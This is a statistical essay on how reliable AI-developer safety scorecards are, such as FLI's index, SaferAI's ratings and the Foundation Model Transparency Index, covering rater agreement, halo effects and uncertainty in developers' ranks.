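For a yes/no item, each developer contributes information of p(1 − p) about the item's difficulty, where p is its chance of a yes. This is at most a quarter, so n developers give a standard error of at least 2/√n logits. With nine developers the minimum is 0.67, which gives a 95% range of about 1.3 logits in each direction, or a factor of 3.7 in the odds. Reducing the range to half a logit in each direction would take at least 62 developers, even if every one had an even chance of a yes. Estimating discriminations as well takes more data, and test makers usually want hundreds of people for that.

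Difficulty estimates are even less precise for items that almost every developer passes or fails. Stelling and colleagues found that among 12 developers, only Anthropic documents a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. If this is treated as a yes/no item, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about one logit, so the true odds could be almost eight times higher or lower. If no developer documented such a position, the difficulty would have no finite estimate.

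Counting unknowns gives the same impression. Masters's model would need 72 thresholds for FLI's six domains, plus nine positions, minus one because the scale's origin can be set anywhere. That makes 80 unknowns, but the July table has only 54 letters. None of them is an A-, A or A+, so the table has no information about the top three thresholds in any domain.

Andrich's model has 25 unknowns, because the domains share their thresholds. Adding a severity for each of the seven experts brings the total to 31, and FLI may have up to 378 grades from which to estimate them. So FLI could probably fit the many-facet model to its confidential data, check whether some experts are much harsher than others, and publish corrected domain scores. The positions of the nine developers would remain uncertain, but each expert's severity would be estimated from all the grades that expert gave.

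Adding items makes the estimates of developers' positions more precise. If scored yes/no, 65 criteria like SaferAI's could locate a developer with a standard error as low as 0.25 logits, compared with 0.82 for six criteria. Graded answers usually carry more information than yes/no answers, so the real errors could be smaller. These figures assume that the item difficulties are known, but estimating those well takes more than 12 developers. Simulations by Sijtsma and colleagues favour the plain total in samples this small.

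### One trait or several

All five models assume that a single trait explains the grades. Under that assumption, domains can differ in difficulty, but a developer that gets a higher grade than another in one domain should not get a lower grade in a different domain, except by chance.

FLI's July letter grades mostly pass this test. When the letters are numbered from 0 for an F to 12 for an A+, each domain's correlation with the total of the other five is between 0.94 and 0.99, except for Current Harms, where it is 0.77. But much of this agreement comes from the large gap between the top three developers and the other six, which appears in almost every domain. Among the lower six, the correlation is -0.07 for Current Harms and 0.65 to 0.96 for four other domains. It can't be calculated for Existential Safety because all six have an F.

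A single-trait model would therefore treat Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's C- in Current Harms, and xAI's F there, as random grading error. These grades more plausibly reflect a second trait, because Current Harms concerns released products, while most of the other domains concern policies, plans and disclosure. Six developers are too few to establish a second trait, but the order of these six depends on whether one exists.

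The agreement between the other domains may be partly an artefact. An expert with a favourable overall impression of a company may grade it higher in every domain, and a company that returns FLI's survey supplies evidence for several domains at once. Both effects would violate the assumption that grades are unrelated once the developer's position is known, and would make the domains look more like measures of one trait than they are.

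Tests of language models also suggest that safety involves several traits. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If model behaviour alone involves three factors, a scorecard that also covers whistleblowing policies and plans for superhuman systems probably involves more. An item response model with several traits could represent them, but it would give each developer a position on each trait, and someone would still have to decide how to weight those positions.

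## How far raters agree

A statistical model can correct for a harsh rater only if there is a record of the grades each rater gave. The same record could be used to measure inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different experts would give the developers the same letter grades after reading the same evidence. Two scorecards built on yes/no questions publish figures on this, but FLI and SaferAI, whose finer scales leave more room for disagreement, do not.

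### Measures of agreement

There are several ways to calculate agreement, and some of them need distances between grades. Here are invented grades from three raters for eight developers:

| Developer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | C | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 4 | C | C | C |
| 5 | D | D | D |
| 6 | D | D | F |
| 7 | F | F | D |
| 8 | F | F | F |

Raw agreement is the share of developers that two raters grade the same. Rater 1 agrees with Rater 2 on six of the eight developers (75%), and with Rater 3 equally often.

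Some of those matches could be luck. Each rater uses each letter twice, so raters who handed out the same letters at random would match a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.67, for both pairs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Plain kappa treats a B against a C as just as large a disagreement as a B against an F, so it ignores both the order of the grades and the distances between them.

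Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In its most common form, it is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the two raters' grades to the average squared distance if their grades were paired at random. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in the grades that comes from differences between developers. The rest comes from the raters' severity and error. Both calculations require a number for each letter grade.

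Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it can handle any number of raters and missing grades, which would suit a panel like FLI's. Its ordinal version calculates the distance between grades from how often the raters used each one. The distance between two neighbouring letters is the average of their two counts, and the distance between letters further apart is the sum of the steps between them.

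The next table gives all five measures under two codings, one with even steps and one in which the step from F to D is three times as large as each of the others (B = 5, C = 4, D = 3, F = 0).

| Measure | Raters 1 and 2, even steps | Raters 1 and 3, even steps | Raters 1 and 2, long bottom step | Raters 1 and 3, long bottom step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
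| Ordinal alpha | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| ICC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

If the grades are evenly spaced, Raters 2 and 3 agree equally well with Rater 1. If the gap between the failing grade and the next one up is larger than the others, Rater 3 agrees with Rater 1 much less than Rater 2 does, because Raters 1 and 3 disagree about which developers fail. If the gap between C and B were the larger one, Rater 3 would agree with Rater 1 better than Rater 2 does. A publisher who cites a high intraclass correlation (ICC) to defend an average of letter grades is therefore assuming distances between grades in both the average and its defence.

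Ordinal alpha has the same value under every order-preserving recoding, but its distances between grades depend on how often each grade occurs. In FLI's published letters for July 2026, F appears 18 times, D- 8 times, and B and B+ once each. If experts' grades had the same frequencies, ordinal alpha would treat the step from F to D- as 13 times as long as the step from B to B+. Adding a few more failing developers to the scorecard would lengthen it further. Ordinal alpha is still a better choice for letter grades than a coding taken from American schools, because anyone can derive its distances from the data, but those distances don't measure differences in safety.

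### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes/no items and checked each company's public documents against them. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

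That label usually describes a value of kappa. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and one from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. In the final scores, companies met 53.3% of the items on average. If both raters said yes at that rate, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time (0.533² + 0.467²). This gives an estimated kappa of (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.51, which is moderate. The raters' own rates may have differed, but even if one rater had said yes in all 117 disagreements, kappa would be only about 0.54, which is still moderate.

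A pooled figure like this also counts agreement on items that don't help to rank companies. All 16 companies got a yes for reporting what their models can do, and none got one for helping citizens understand AI. Raters who agree on such items agree about how demanding the commitments are, but they might still disagree about which company does better.

We can roughly remove that credit by calculating chance agreement separately for each item as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of companies that meet the item. Wang and colleagues report that an average of 8.5 companies met each item, with a standard deviation of 4.9. This makes the average chance agreement about 69%, and kappa drops to about 0.21. I suspect this kappa is too low, since the calculation uses the final scores in place of each rater's own. If one rater read an item more strictly than the other, chance agreement on it would be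 lower and kappa higher. But the agreement that matters for a ranking could be much weaker than we would infer from 75.6%.

If the disagreements were spread evenly, each company had about seven disputed items out of 30. OpenAI had a final count of 25 items, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The order of the top four therefore depends on how the researchers settled the disagreements. Apple, with 4 items, was too far behind the leaders for any plausible settlement to close the gap.

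### Agreement reached by discussion

All the researchers discussed each disputed score until they agreed. The final scores therefore have 100% agreement, but this doesn't show whether another team would have reached the same scores.

One of the harder cases for Wang and colleagues was whether Meta protects children. Meta works with two child-protection organisations, but its end-to-end encryption prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation on its platforms. They gave Meta the point because their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. A team that used the opposite rule, which is also defensible, would have reached full agreement too, but on a different score for Meta.

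Discussion can also improve scores, for example when one rater has found a document that the other missed. So the sensible procedure is to record independent scores first and discuss them afterwards, which is what Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index does. Two members of its team score every combination of developer and question before they talk:

| Edition | Scores | Disagreements | Raw agreement |
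|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. If chance agreement was about the same in 2025, kappa rose to about 0.76. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on this index, and two of them also work on it, so the gap between the index's 0.67 and their 0.51 probably comes more from the questions than from the people. The index team wrote its own questions, whereas Wang and colleagues took their items on the White House commitments verbatim from a three-page political document. They name its vague wording as a main source of disagreement, and they were also refining their criteria while they scored.

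According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), raters worked from reports developers submitted that year, whereas in 2023 they searched for the evidence themselves. The standard for each question and the agreement rate stayed the same. This suggests that most disagreements in 2023 were about how to interpret the evidence rather than where to find it, although the two editions did not cover all the same developers.

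Developers can then respond, which may affect the published scores more than the raters' disagreements do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions each. The raters had disagreed on an average of 10.6 questions per company. Many of the companies' changes may not have affected the score, but the agreement rate still describes the scores before companies responded rather than the published ones.

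SaferAI has no comparable figure because nobody independently scored its criteria a second time. Its reviewers started from another researcher's drafts, and the group revised these until little disagreement remained. Reviewers who see a draft score of 50% and a written argument for it will probably choose that score more often than reviewers who start from scratch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

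The published reasons are more useful than an agreement figure for checking any one score. They are less useful for checking the overall ranking, because hardly anyone will check all 780 scores.

A second, independent set of scores would be especially useful for G42, because SaferAI had helped to write its framework. G42 came third, three points ahead of Meta. Nothing suggests that the raters favoured it deliberately, but people who helped to draft a policy know the intended meaning of its vague sentences and may also share its authors' idea of what a good policy contains. Further discussion among the same colleagues would not remove either effect. Two outsiders could test for it by scoring G42's and Meta's frameworks on all 65 criteria, a total of 130 judgments each.

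### When severity cancels out

The Future of Life Institute discloses less about its raters' agreement than any of these projects. It keeps individual grades confidential and does not say how many experts graded each domain. It does acknowledge a tension between letting experts weight items as they see fit and keeping their grades consistent.

The panel's comments suggest some disagreement. In Risk Assessment, two experts singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research. In Governance and Accountability, FLI reports that the experts "diverged" on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three have an F in that domain, so readers can't tell from the table that the experts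 disagreed.

How much disagreement matters depends on the kind of disagreement and on the claim the ratings are used to support. Suppose one rater gives six developers B, B, C, C, D and D, and a harsher one gives them C, C, D, D, F and F. They never give a developer the same grade, and kappa is -0.29, but they rank the developers identically. The ICC has two versions for this reason. If the grades are treated as evenly spaced, the version for consistency, which ignores differences in severity, is 1.0 here, and the version for absolute agreement is 0.62. FLI's ranking needs consistency, while its claim that no company deserves better than a C+ needs absolute agreement.

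Severity cancels out of comparisons between developers if the same raters grade all of them and each rater lowers every grade by the same amount. Letter grades don't quite meet the second condition. In FLI's coding, a rater who always grades one step below the rest of the panel turns a C+ into a C, which lowers the score by 0.3 points, and a D- into an F, which lowers it by 0.7. The gap between two developers with those grades grows from 1.6 to 2.0. The same rater removes the gap between a D- and an F, because both developers get an F. A third of FLI's published letters are Fs, so severity could easily affect the distances among the lower companies and produce ties there.

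Raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores. This could affect SaferAI's ranking, because a separate researcher drafted its governance scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance but trails by a net 10 points on the other three dimensions. If the governance scores had been about 30% less spread out, the two companies would have tied for first place.

FLI's averages could be reliable even if agreement between individual experts were low. If r is the reliability of one rater's grades, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With an r of 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.75 for three raters and 0.88 for seven. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and its result, like the ICC, depends on how the grades are coded as numbers. Because reliability also depends on the number of raters, it would be useful to publish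 the number of experts in each domain, even without their grades.

### Changes of panel

Differences in how severely experts grade do not cancel out in a comparison of editions with different panels. Two of the eight experts on the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 panel, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left before the July 2026 edition, and Robert Trager joined the six who stayed.

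If everyone had graded every domain, and the two who left had been half a grade point more generous than their colleagues, their departure alone would have lowered every score by about 0.13. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud all fell by less than that, so a reader can't tell whether these four companies got slightly worse, stayed the same or got slightly better. The larger changes, such as xAI's fall of 0.52 and Meta's rise of 0.22, are harder to explain this way, partly because a change in the panel's severity would tend to move all the companies in the same direction.

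The domains show a clearer pattern. This table averages the letters of the eight companies that appear both in the July edition and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), using FLI's coding:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.70 | 1.11 | -0.59 |
| Current Harms | 1.36 | 1.44 | +0.08 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.28 | 1.39 | +0.11 |
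| Existential Safety | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.08 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.50 | 1.09 | -0.41 |
| Information Sharing | 2.01 | 1.71 | -0.30 |

Scores fell sharply in three domains and rose slightly in the other three. In Risk Assessment, six of the eight companies received a lower grade, Google DeepMind kept its C+, and Meta improved. Such a broad fall could mean that the domain's graders had become stricter, or that the companies' tests were no longer adequate for stronger models.

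The two departures probably can't account for all of the 0.59-point fall in Risk Assessment. If Hadfield-Menell and Newman had made up a quarter of those grading it, their grades would have had to average about 2.4 points above the others' to cause that fall. If they had made up half, the gap would still have had to be about 1.2 points, which is more than a full letter. A stricter newcomer or higher expectations among the returning experts could explain some of the rest. If FLI recalculated both editions with only the six returning experts, any remaining fall would come from changes in the evidence or in those experts' standards.

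The safest comparison is between a company's change in grade and the average change in that domain. Anthropic's fall from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment is 0.7 points, about the same as the average fall, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. Google DeepMind's unchanged C+ is a gain relative to the others.

### Halo effects

A halo effect is a rater's tendency to grade a developer similarly on everything because their overall impression of it influences each judgment. Raters who share an impression will agree closely, so a high agreement figure can't rule out a halo effect and may result from one.

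Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe what looks like a strong case. A global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel watched each vendor's demonstration and scored its platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as memory, planning and support for open protocols. To see how closely the dimensions moved together, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variation in the total with the variation in its k parts:

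α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total).

The nine dimensions had an alpha of 0.98, and a value near 1 means that they rise and fall together. Eight of them had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. There is little obvious reason for good memory and support for open protocols to go together so closely in products with such different origins. The researchers concluded that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". The half was ease of use, the only dimension that the raters clearly judged separately.

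The same formula gives an alpha of 0.97 for FLI's six domains in July 2026, but only 0.71 among the lower six companies. The higher figure doesn't prove that a halo effect influenced FLI's experts, because real links between safety practices would also produce a high alpha. In Current Harms, the panel graded Meta below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which shows that it could depart from its general impression of a company.

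Ali and colleagues recommend that buyers use specialist panels for different dimensions, score the dimensions in separate sessions, and require separate evidence for each. FLI already uses specialists and a separate evidence sheet for each domain, but the sheets name the companies, and experts in the field already have opinions about Anthropic and xAI. Hiding the names would help only partly, since an expert would recognise many of the documents. It would be more practical to have experts grade all nine companies on one item before moving to the next, in a different order each time.

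In the bank's project, the laboratory kept only the average scores, so nobody can now calculate how far its raters agreed. The decimals suggest that between three and ten people rated each vendor (a score of 7.44 is 67/9, for example). If so, the vendors had different panels, and differences in how harshly the raters scored did not cancel out when the vendors were compared. The panel's discussion produced the same ranking as the scores, but the researchers point out that this was not independent confirmation, because the same people produced both.

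### Confidential grades and what could be published

There are good reasons to keep individual grades confidential. Some of FLI's experts work in a small field where the companies they grade also hire their students, fund research and decide who gets early access to models. An expert may be tempted to give a D instead of an F if the company will see who gave it. Publication could also lower grades, if an expert wants to look tough or match what respected colleagues gave last time. A company that dislikes its score could attack the harshest grader instead of answering the criticism.

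These reasons are weaker for experts who already criticise the companies openly. David Krueger, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's page about the index. But other panel members may prefer to be more discreet, and publishing only some of the grades would put pressure on them.

Confidentiality protects the link between an expert and a grade. FLI could release a good deal without revealing that link:

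- the number of experts who graded each domain;
- ordinal alpha, pooled over all domains, and both versions of the ICC with the coding stated;
- the share of pairs of grades that are identical, one step apart, or further apart;
- the spread of the experts' severities, without names;
- average scores for both editions from the six returning experts;
- for each pair of neighbouring companies, whether their order survives the removal of any one expert.

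With panels this small, FLI would have to be careful about which figures it publishes. If only two experts graded a domain, each can already work out the other's grade from the exact average. Publishing the highest and lowest grades would then reveal both to everyone, though not who gave which. Even publishing a company's score without its harshest grader would reveal that expert's grade, because anyone could calculate it from the two averages and the number of experts. Saying only whether the companies' order stays the same without that grader would reveal much less. FLI could also withhold figures for any domain with fewer than, say, four graders and include those grades only in the pooled results.

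FLI could do all of this without new grading, since it must already have the individual grades to calculate its averages. Before the next edition, it could ask the experts to consent to the release of such statistics. SaferAI, however, would first have to collect independent scores. A second researcher could score a random tenth of the criteria for each framework without seeing the drafts, which would take about 80 judgments.

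## How certain a developer's rank is

How certain a developer's rank is depends as much on the gaps between its score and its neighbours' scores as on how much the experts disagree. In FLI's July 2026 index, Meta scored 1.32 and would still be fourth with any score from 0.89 to 2.00. Z.ai scored 0.88 and would lose fifth place if its score fell by only 0.02. Even if the two scores are equally uncertain, Z.ai's rank is much less certain than Meta's.

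### League tables of schools and surgeons

Statisticians faced this problem in the 1990s, when British and American authorities published exam results and death rates, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) used A-level results from 325 schools and colleges. British students take these exams at about 18. After adjusting for the same students' results at 16, they estimated that about two-thirds of pairs of institutions were too close to separate. They thought people could use such a ranking to pick out a few extreme cases for further study, but not to establish how good any one school was.

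Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at 17 heart surgeons in New York State, which had published each surgeon's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The ranks were so uncertain that they could place only five surgeons confidently in the upper or lower half of the list. Other researchers had noticed that 46% of surgeons changed halves within a year, and blamed the way the death rates were adjusted. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that ranks will always move like this when people have broadly similar results.

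*Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* reports a similar result for nine British hospital units, the same number as the developers FLI rated. The units' ranks overlapped widely and fluctuated substantially over six years.

More accurate scores don't always make ranks more certain. For 15 Scottish health boards, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used a model that pulls each board's estimate toward the average. This made the individual estimates more accurate but also moved them closer together, so the ranks became even less certain.

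### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a developer's rank is the list of positions that the developer could plausibly hold. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to construct one, using an example that ranks five American areas by how well children from poor families do later in life.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Possible ranks (95%) |
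|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

The possible ranks for Trenton come from four steps:

1. Subtract each of the other four estimates from Trenton's.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all four intervals contain the true differences with 95% confidence.
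3. Count the areas that are clearly better (only Linton) and clearly worse (only Albany).
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number of better areas, which is 2. The worst is the total number of areas minus the number of worse ones, which is 4.

Albany has by far the most precise estimate in the table, but its rank is still uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan could be below Albany. A developer's rank could likewise be uncertain even if all the experts agree on its grades, because they may disagree about its neighbour's.

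The method looks at the differences between scores because separate error bars are easy to misread. Two developers' scores can differ significantly even when their bars overlap. If each score has a standard error of 1, the 95% bars overlap until the scores are 3.92 apart. But the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 1.41, so a gap of 2.77 is already significant.

Comparing many developers at once makes their ranks less certain. Nine developers form 36 pairs, and some of those will look different by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for all nine, a gap has to exceed 3.10 times its standard error for the whole set of ranks to have 95% confidence, instead of the 1.96 times needed for a single pair.

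Some rankings are much more reliable than others. Mogstad and colleagues found that the top and bottom of the PISA table, which compares countries by students' test results, were fairly reliable. In the national ranking of American areas, they could rarely tell whether a given place was high or low. They also re-examined a Seattle experiment that helped poor families move to areas ranked in the top third for upward mobility. Those areas did not have significantly higher mobility than the others, so the families may have moved because of a difference that was only noise.

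A simpler method is to simulate new data many times and record how each rank varies, as Goldstein and Spiegelhalter did. Mogstad and colleagues prove that this can fail badly when several true values are nearly equal, which is when readers most need a warning. Their method needs only the scores and an estimate of how the errors vary together, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for it. The method's general guarantee holds for large samples, but a panel of seven is small. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) addresses that limitation.

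### A report card for employers

In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) offer a rule for deciding what to publish when ranks are uncertain, and apply it to large American employers. They had sent each firm up to 1,000 invented job applications, with names that suggested a Black or a white applicant, and recorded which applicants the firm contacted. The 97 firms they graded favoured white names by roughly 10% on average, and the typical standard error for a single firm was just as large.

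Their rule treats each pair of firms as a bet. Ordering the pair correctly wins 0.25 points, ordering it wrongly loses 1 point, and declaring a tie scores nothing. If p is the probability that the proposed order is right, the bet is worth taking when

0.25p − (1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 80%. A publisher who minds mistakes less can raise the prize. At 1 point for a correct order, any probability above 50% is enough, and every firm gets its own rank.

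Ties made pair by pair can contradict each other. Suppose the estimates for three firms are 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard error of 1. The probability that the first firm is above the third is 92%, but the probability that the first is above the second is only 76%, as is the probability that the second is above the third. The rule would tie the second firm with both of the others but rank the first above the third. Kline and colleagues therefore choose all the grades together to maximize the expected total score. In this example, three separate grades score 0.05, a three-way tie scores 0, and two grades score 0.10, whether the second firm shares a grade with the first or the third.

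This gave three grades for the 97 employers. Two firms got the worst grade, 14 got the best, and 81 got the middle one. The researchers then added information about each firm's industry, which predicts discrimination well, and got four grades. In the table below, the rank correlation is the share of all pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The third column is calculated from the published error rates and the number of firms in each grade.

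| Report card | Pairs misordered, of all pairs | Pairs misordered, of those not tied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rank for every firm | 27% | 27% | 0.46 |
| Three grades | 3.9% | 14% | 0.21 |
| A rank for every firm, using industry | 20% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Four grades, using industry | 5.6% | 10% | 0.46 |

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a summary for general readers from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, uses the first figure for three grades to say that they give misleading information "less than 4% of the time". That is correct for a randomly chosen pair of firms, but most pairs share a grade and so can't be in the wrong order. When two firms have different grades, their order is wrong about 14% of the time. Most of those errors are between neighbouring grades, and the rate is only 0.8% between the best and worst grades.

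Using industry to grade firms improves accuracy on average, but Kline and colleagues acknowledge that it can make grades less accurate for firms that are atypical of their industry. Disney's own result slightly favoured Black names, with a large standard error, and it got the middle grade. Once the model included industry, Disney moved to the worst grade, because the jobs in the study were mostly in its shops and other retailers discriminated heavily. The grouping of industries also matters. An earlier version of *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) used a different grouping and put five firms in the worst grade instead of nine. A safety scorecard could improve its average accuracy in the same way by pulling Chinese developers' ratings toward the Chinese average, but a Chinese developer with unusually good practices would have good reason to object.

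### An illustration with FLI's scores

The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish the spread of its experts' grades, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose four experts grade each domain, their grades for a developer have a standard deviation of 0.7 points (about the distance from a C+ to a B), and their errors are independent.

1. The average of four grades in a domain has a standard error of 0.7/√4 = 0.35.
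2. The average of six domains has a standard error of 0.35/√6 = 0.14.
3. The difference between two developers has a standard error of 0.14 × √2 = 0.20.

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is 0.27, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is 0.69, or 3.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant even after correcting for all 36 comparisons. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is 0.01, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. FLI would need more than 6,000 experts in every domain for a gap that small to be significant.

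The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time and gives each lead in standard errors.

| Assumption | Standard error of a difference | Anthropic over OpenAI (0.38) | OpenAI over Google DeepMind (0.27) | Google DeepMind over Meta (0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, spread of 0.7 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Seven experts, spread of 0.5 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Three experts, spread of 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
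| As in the first row, but half the variance is severity toward all developers alike | 0.14 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| As in the first row, but half the variance is an opinion of the developer that affects every domain | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

An expert's general severity again cancels out, but the halo effect in the last row remains. Averaging six domains doesn't remove it if the same four experts grade all six, and then even Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is no longer certain. Each FLI expert grades only some domains, which should limit the effect.

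Here are the possible ranks under the first and last rows, by the method of Mogstad and colleagues:

| Developer | Score | Published rank | Possible ranks, independent errors | Possible ranks, opinions shared across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 9 |
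| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 4 to 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 4 to 9 | 3 to 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 9 |

The ranges for the lowest-ranked developers are probably too wide. When nearly all the experts give a developer an F, their ratings can't differ by much, so the true spread for DeepSeek and Mistral is likely well below 0.7. If the spread were 0.4 for the lowest five, both would be clearly behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

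These results are compatible with the recalculated rankings, in which OpenAI stayed ahead of Google DeepMind under every recoding and all weights. The recalculations kept the letter grades fixed, so OpenAI's lead could still depend on who assigned them. The two companies have the same letter in three domains, and OpenAI is one step ahead in each of the others. One step is 0.3 points, which is less than the assumed standard error of 0.49 for the difference between two domain grades.

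### What an error is when the panel is chosen

A standard error usually describes how far a random sample might differ from the population. FLI rates every developer it wants to compare, and it chose its experts for their knowledge rather than at random, so the scores may not contain any sampling error.

The panel put OpenAI 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind, and as a record of what these seven people decided, that gap is certain. But most readers want to know whether other competent experts would agree, and for that purpose the panel represents a larger group. Similarly, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had the results of every student in a year, but treated them as a sample because they wanted to know how a school would affect future students. Kline and colleagues ask how often their grades would be wrong if they reran the experiment with new jobs at the same firms.

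The argument is weaker when panelists are chosen rather than randomly sampled. FLI's panelists have to disagree about as much as experts in general do for the spread in their grades to indicate how much another panel's grades would differ. If FLI tends to choose people who share its concerns, any calculation from their grades would understate the uncertainty.

In a group of four, each expert supplies a quarter of the average. If one of them rated OpenAI a full letter lower relative to Google DeepMind in every domain, OpenAI's lead would shrink by 0.25 points and nearly disappear. Replacing a single expert could therefore bring the two companies level, whether or not the experts are a random sample.

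None of this covers mistakes that all the experts share. They read the same evidence sheets, and FLI says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. If a company overstated its testing, all seven experts could give it the same inflated grade. The standard error would then be zero, but the ranking would still not reflect how safe the developers are.

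### Tiers, ties and new boundaries

The case for publishing tiers is that readers take ranks literally, and a company can announce that it has overtaken a rival when nothing has changed. Kline and colleagues add that a confident but wrong order will mislead readers who already know enough to choose well between two tied firms. The 80% threshold is right when 60% of readers know this much, and it should be higher if more do.

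The number of tiers depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on the noise. Under the first set of assumptions above, with probabilities taken directly from the gaps, the 80% rule would divide FLI's nine developers into seven tiers. The only ties would be between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and between DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI would stay ahead of Google DeepMind because a lead of 1.3 standard errors is about 91% likely to be real, but those two would also tie at a 95% threshold.

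The higher threshold also produces inconsistent ties lower in the ranking. Z.ai ties with xAI and xAI ties with DeepSeek, but Z.ai is clearly ahead of DeepSeek. Under the betting rule, dividing the lowest five into two tiers, with the break between xAI and DeepSeek, scores almost exactly the same as leaving all five tied. A publisher would have to choose, and xAI would reasonably ask why it was in one tier and not the other.

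The main objection to tiers is that they replace many small distinctions with a few large ones, and a company near a boundary has more to lose. FLI's letter grades already do this, with boundaries set at fixed scores regardless of uncertainty. Basing the boundaries on uncertainty would be an improvement, but some developer would still be just below one. Ties also discard information. For the employers, three grades had less than half the rank correlation of a full ranking. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind on safety, with no other information, should still pick the one with the higher score.

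Ranges of possible ranks avoid most of this, because neighbouring ranges can overlap and nobody has to choose a cutoff. "OpenAI, first to third" is harder to put in a headline than "OpenAI, second", but it isn't difficult to read. Kline and colleagues print each firm's individual rank and grade alongside an estimate, with an interval, of how much it discriminates. FLI could do the same.

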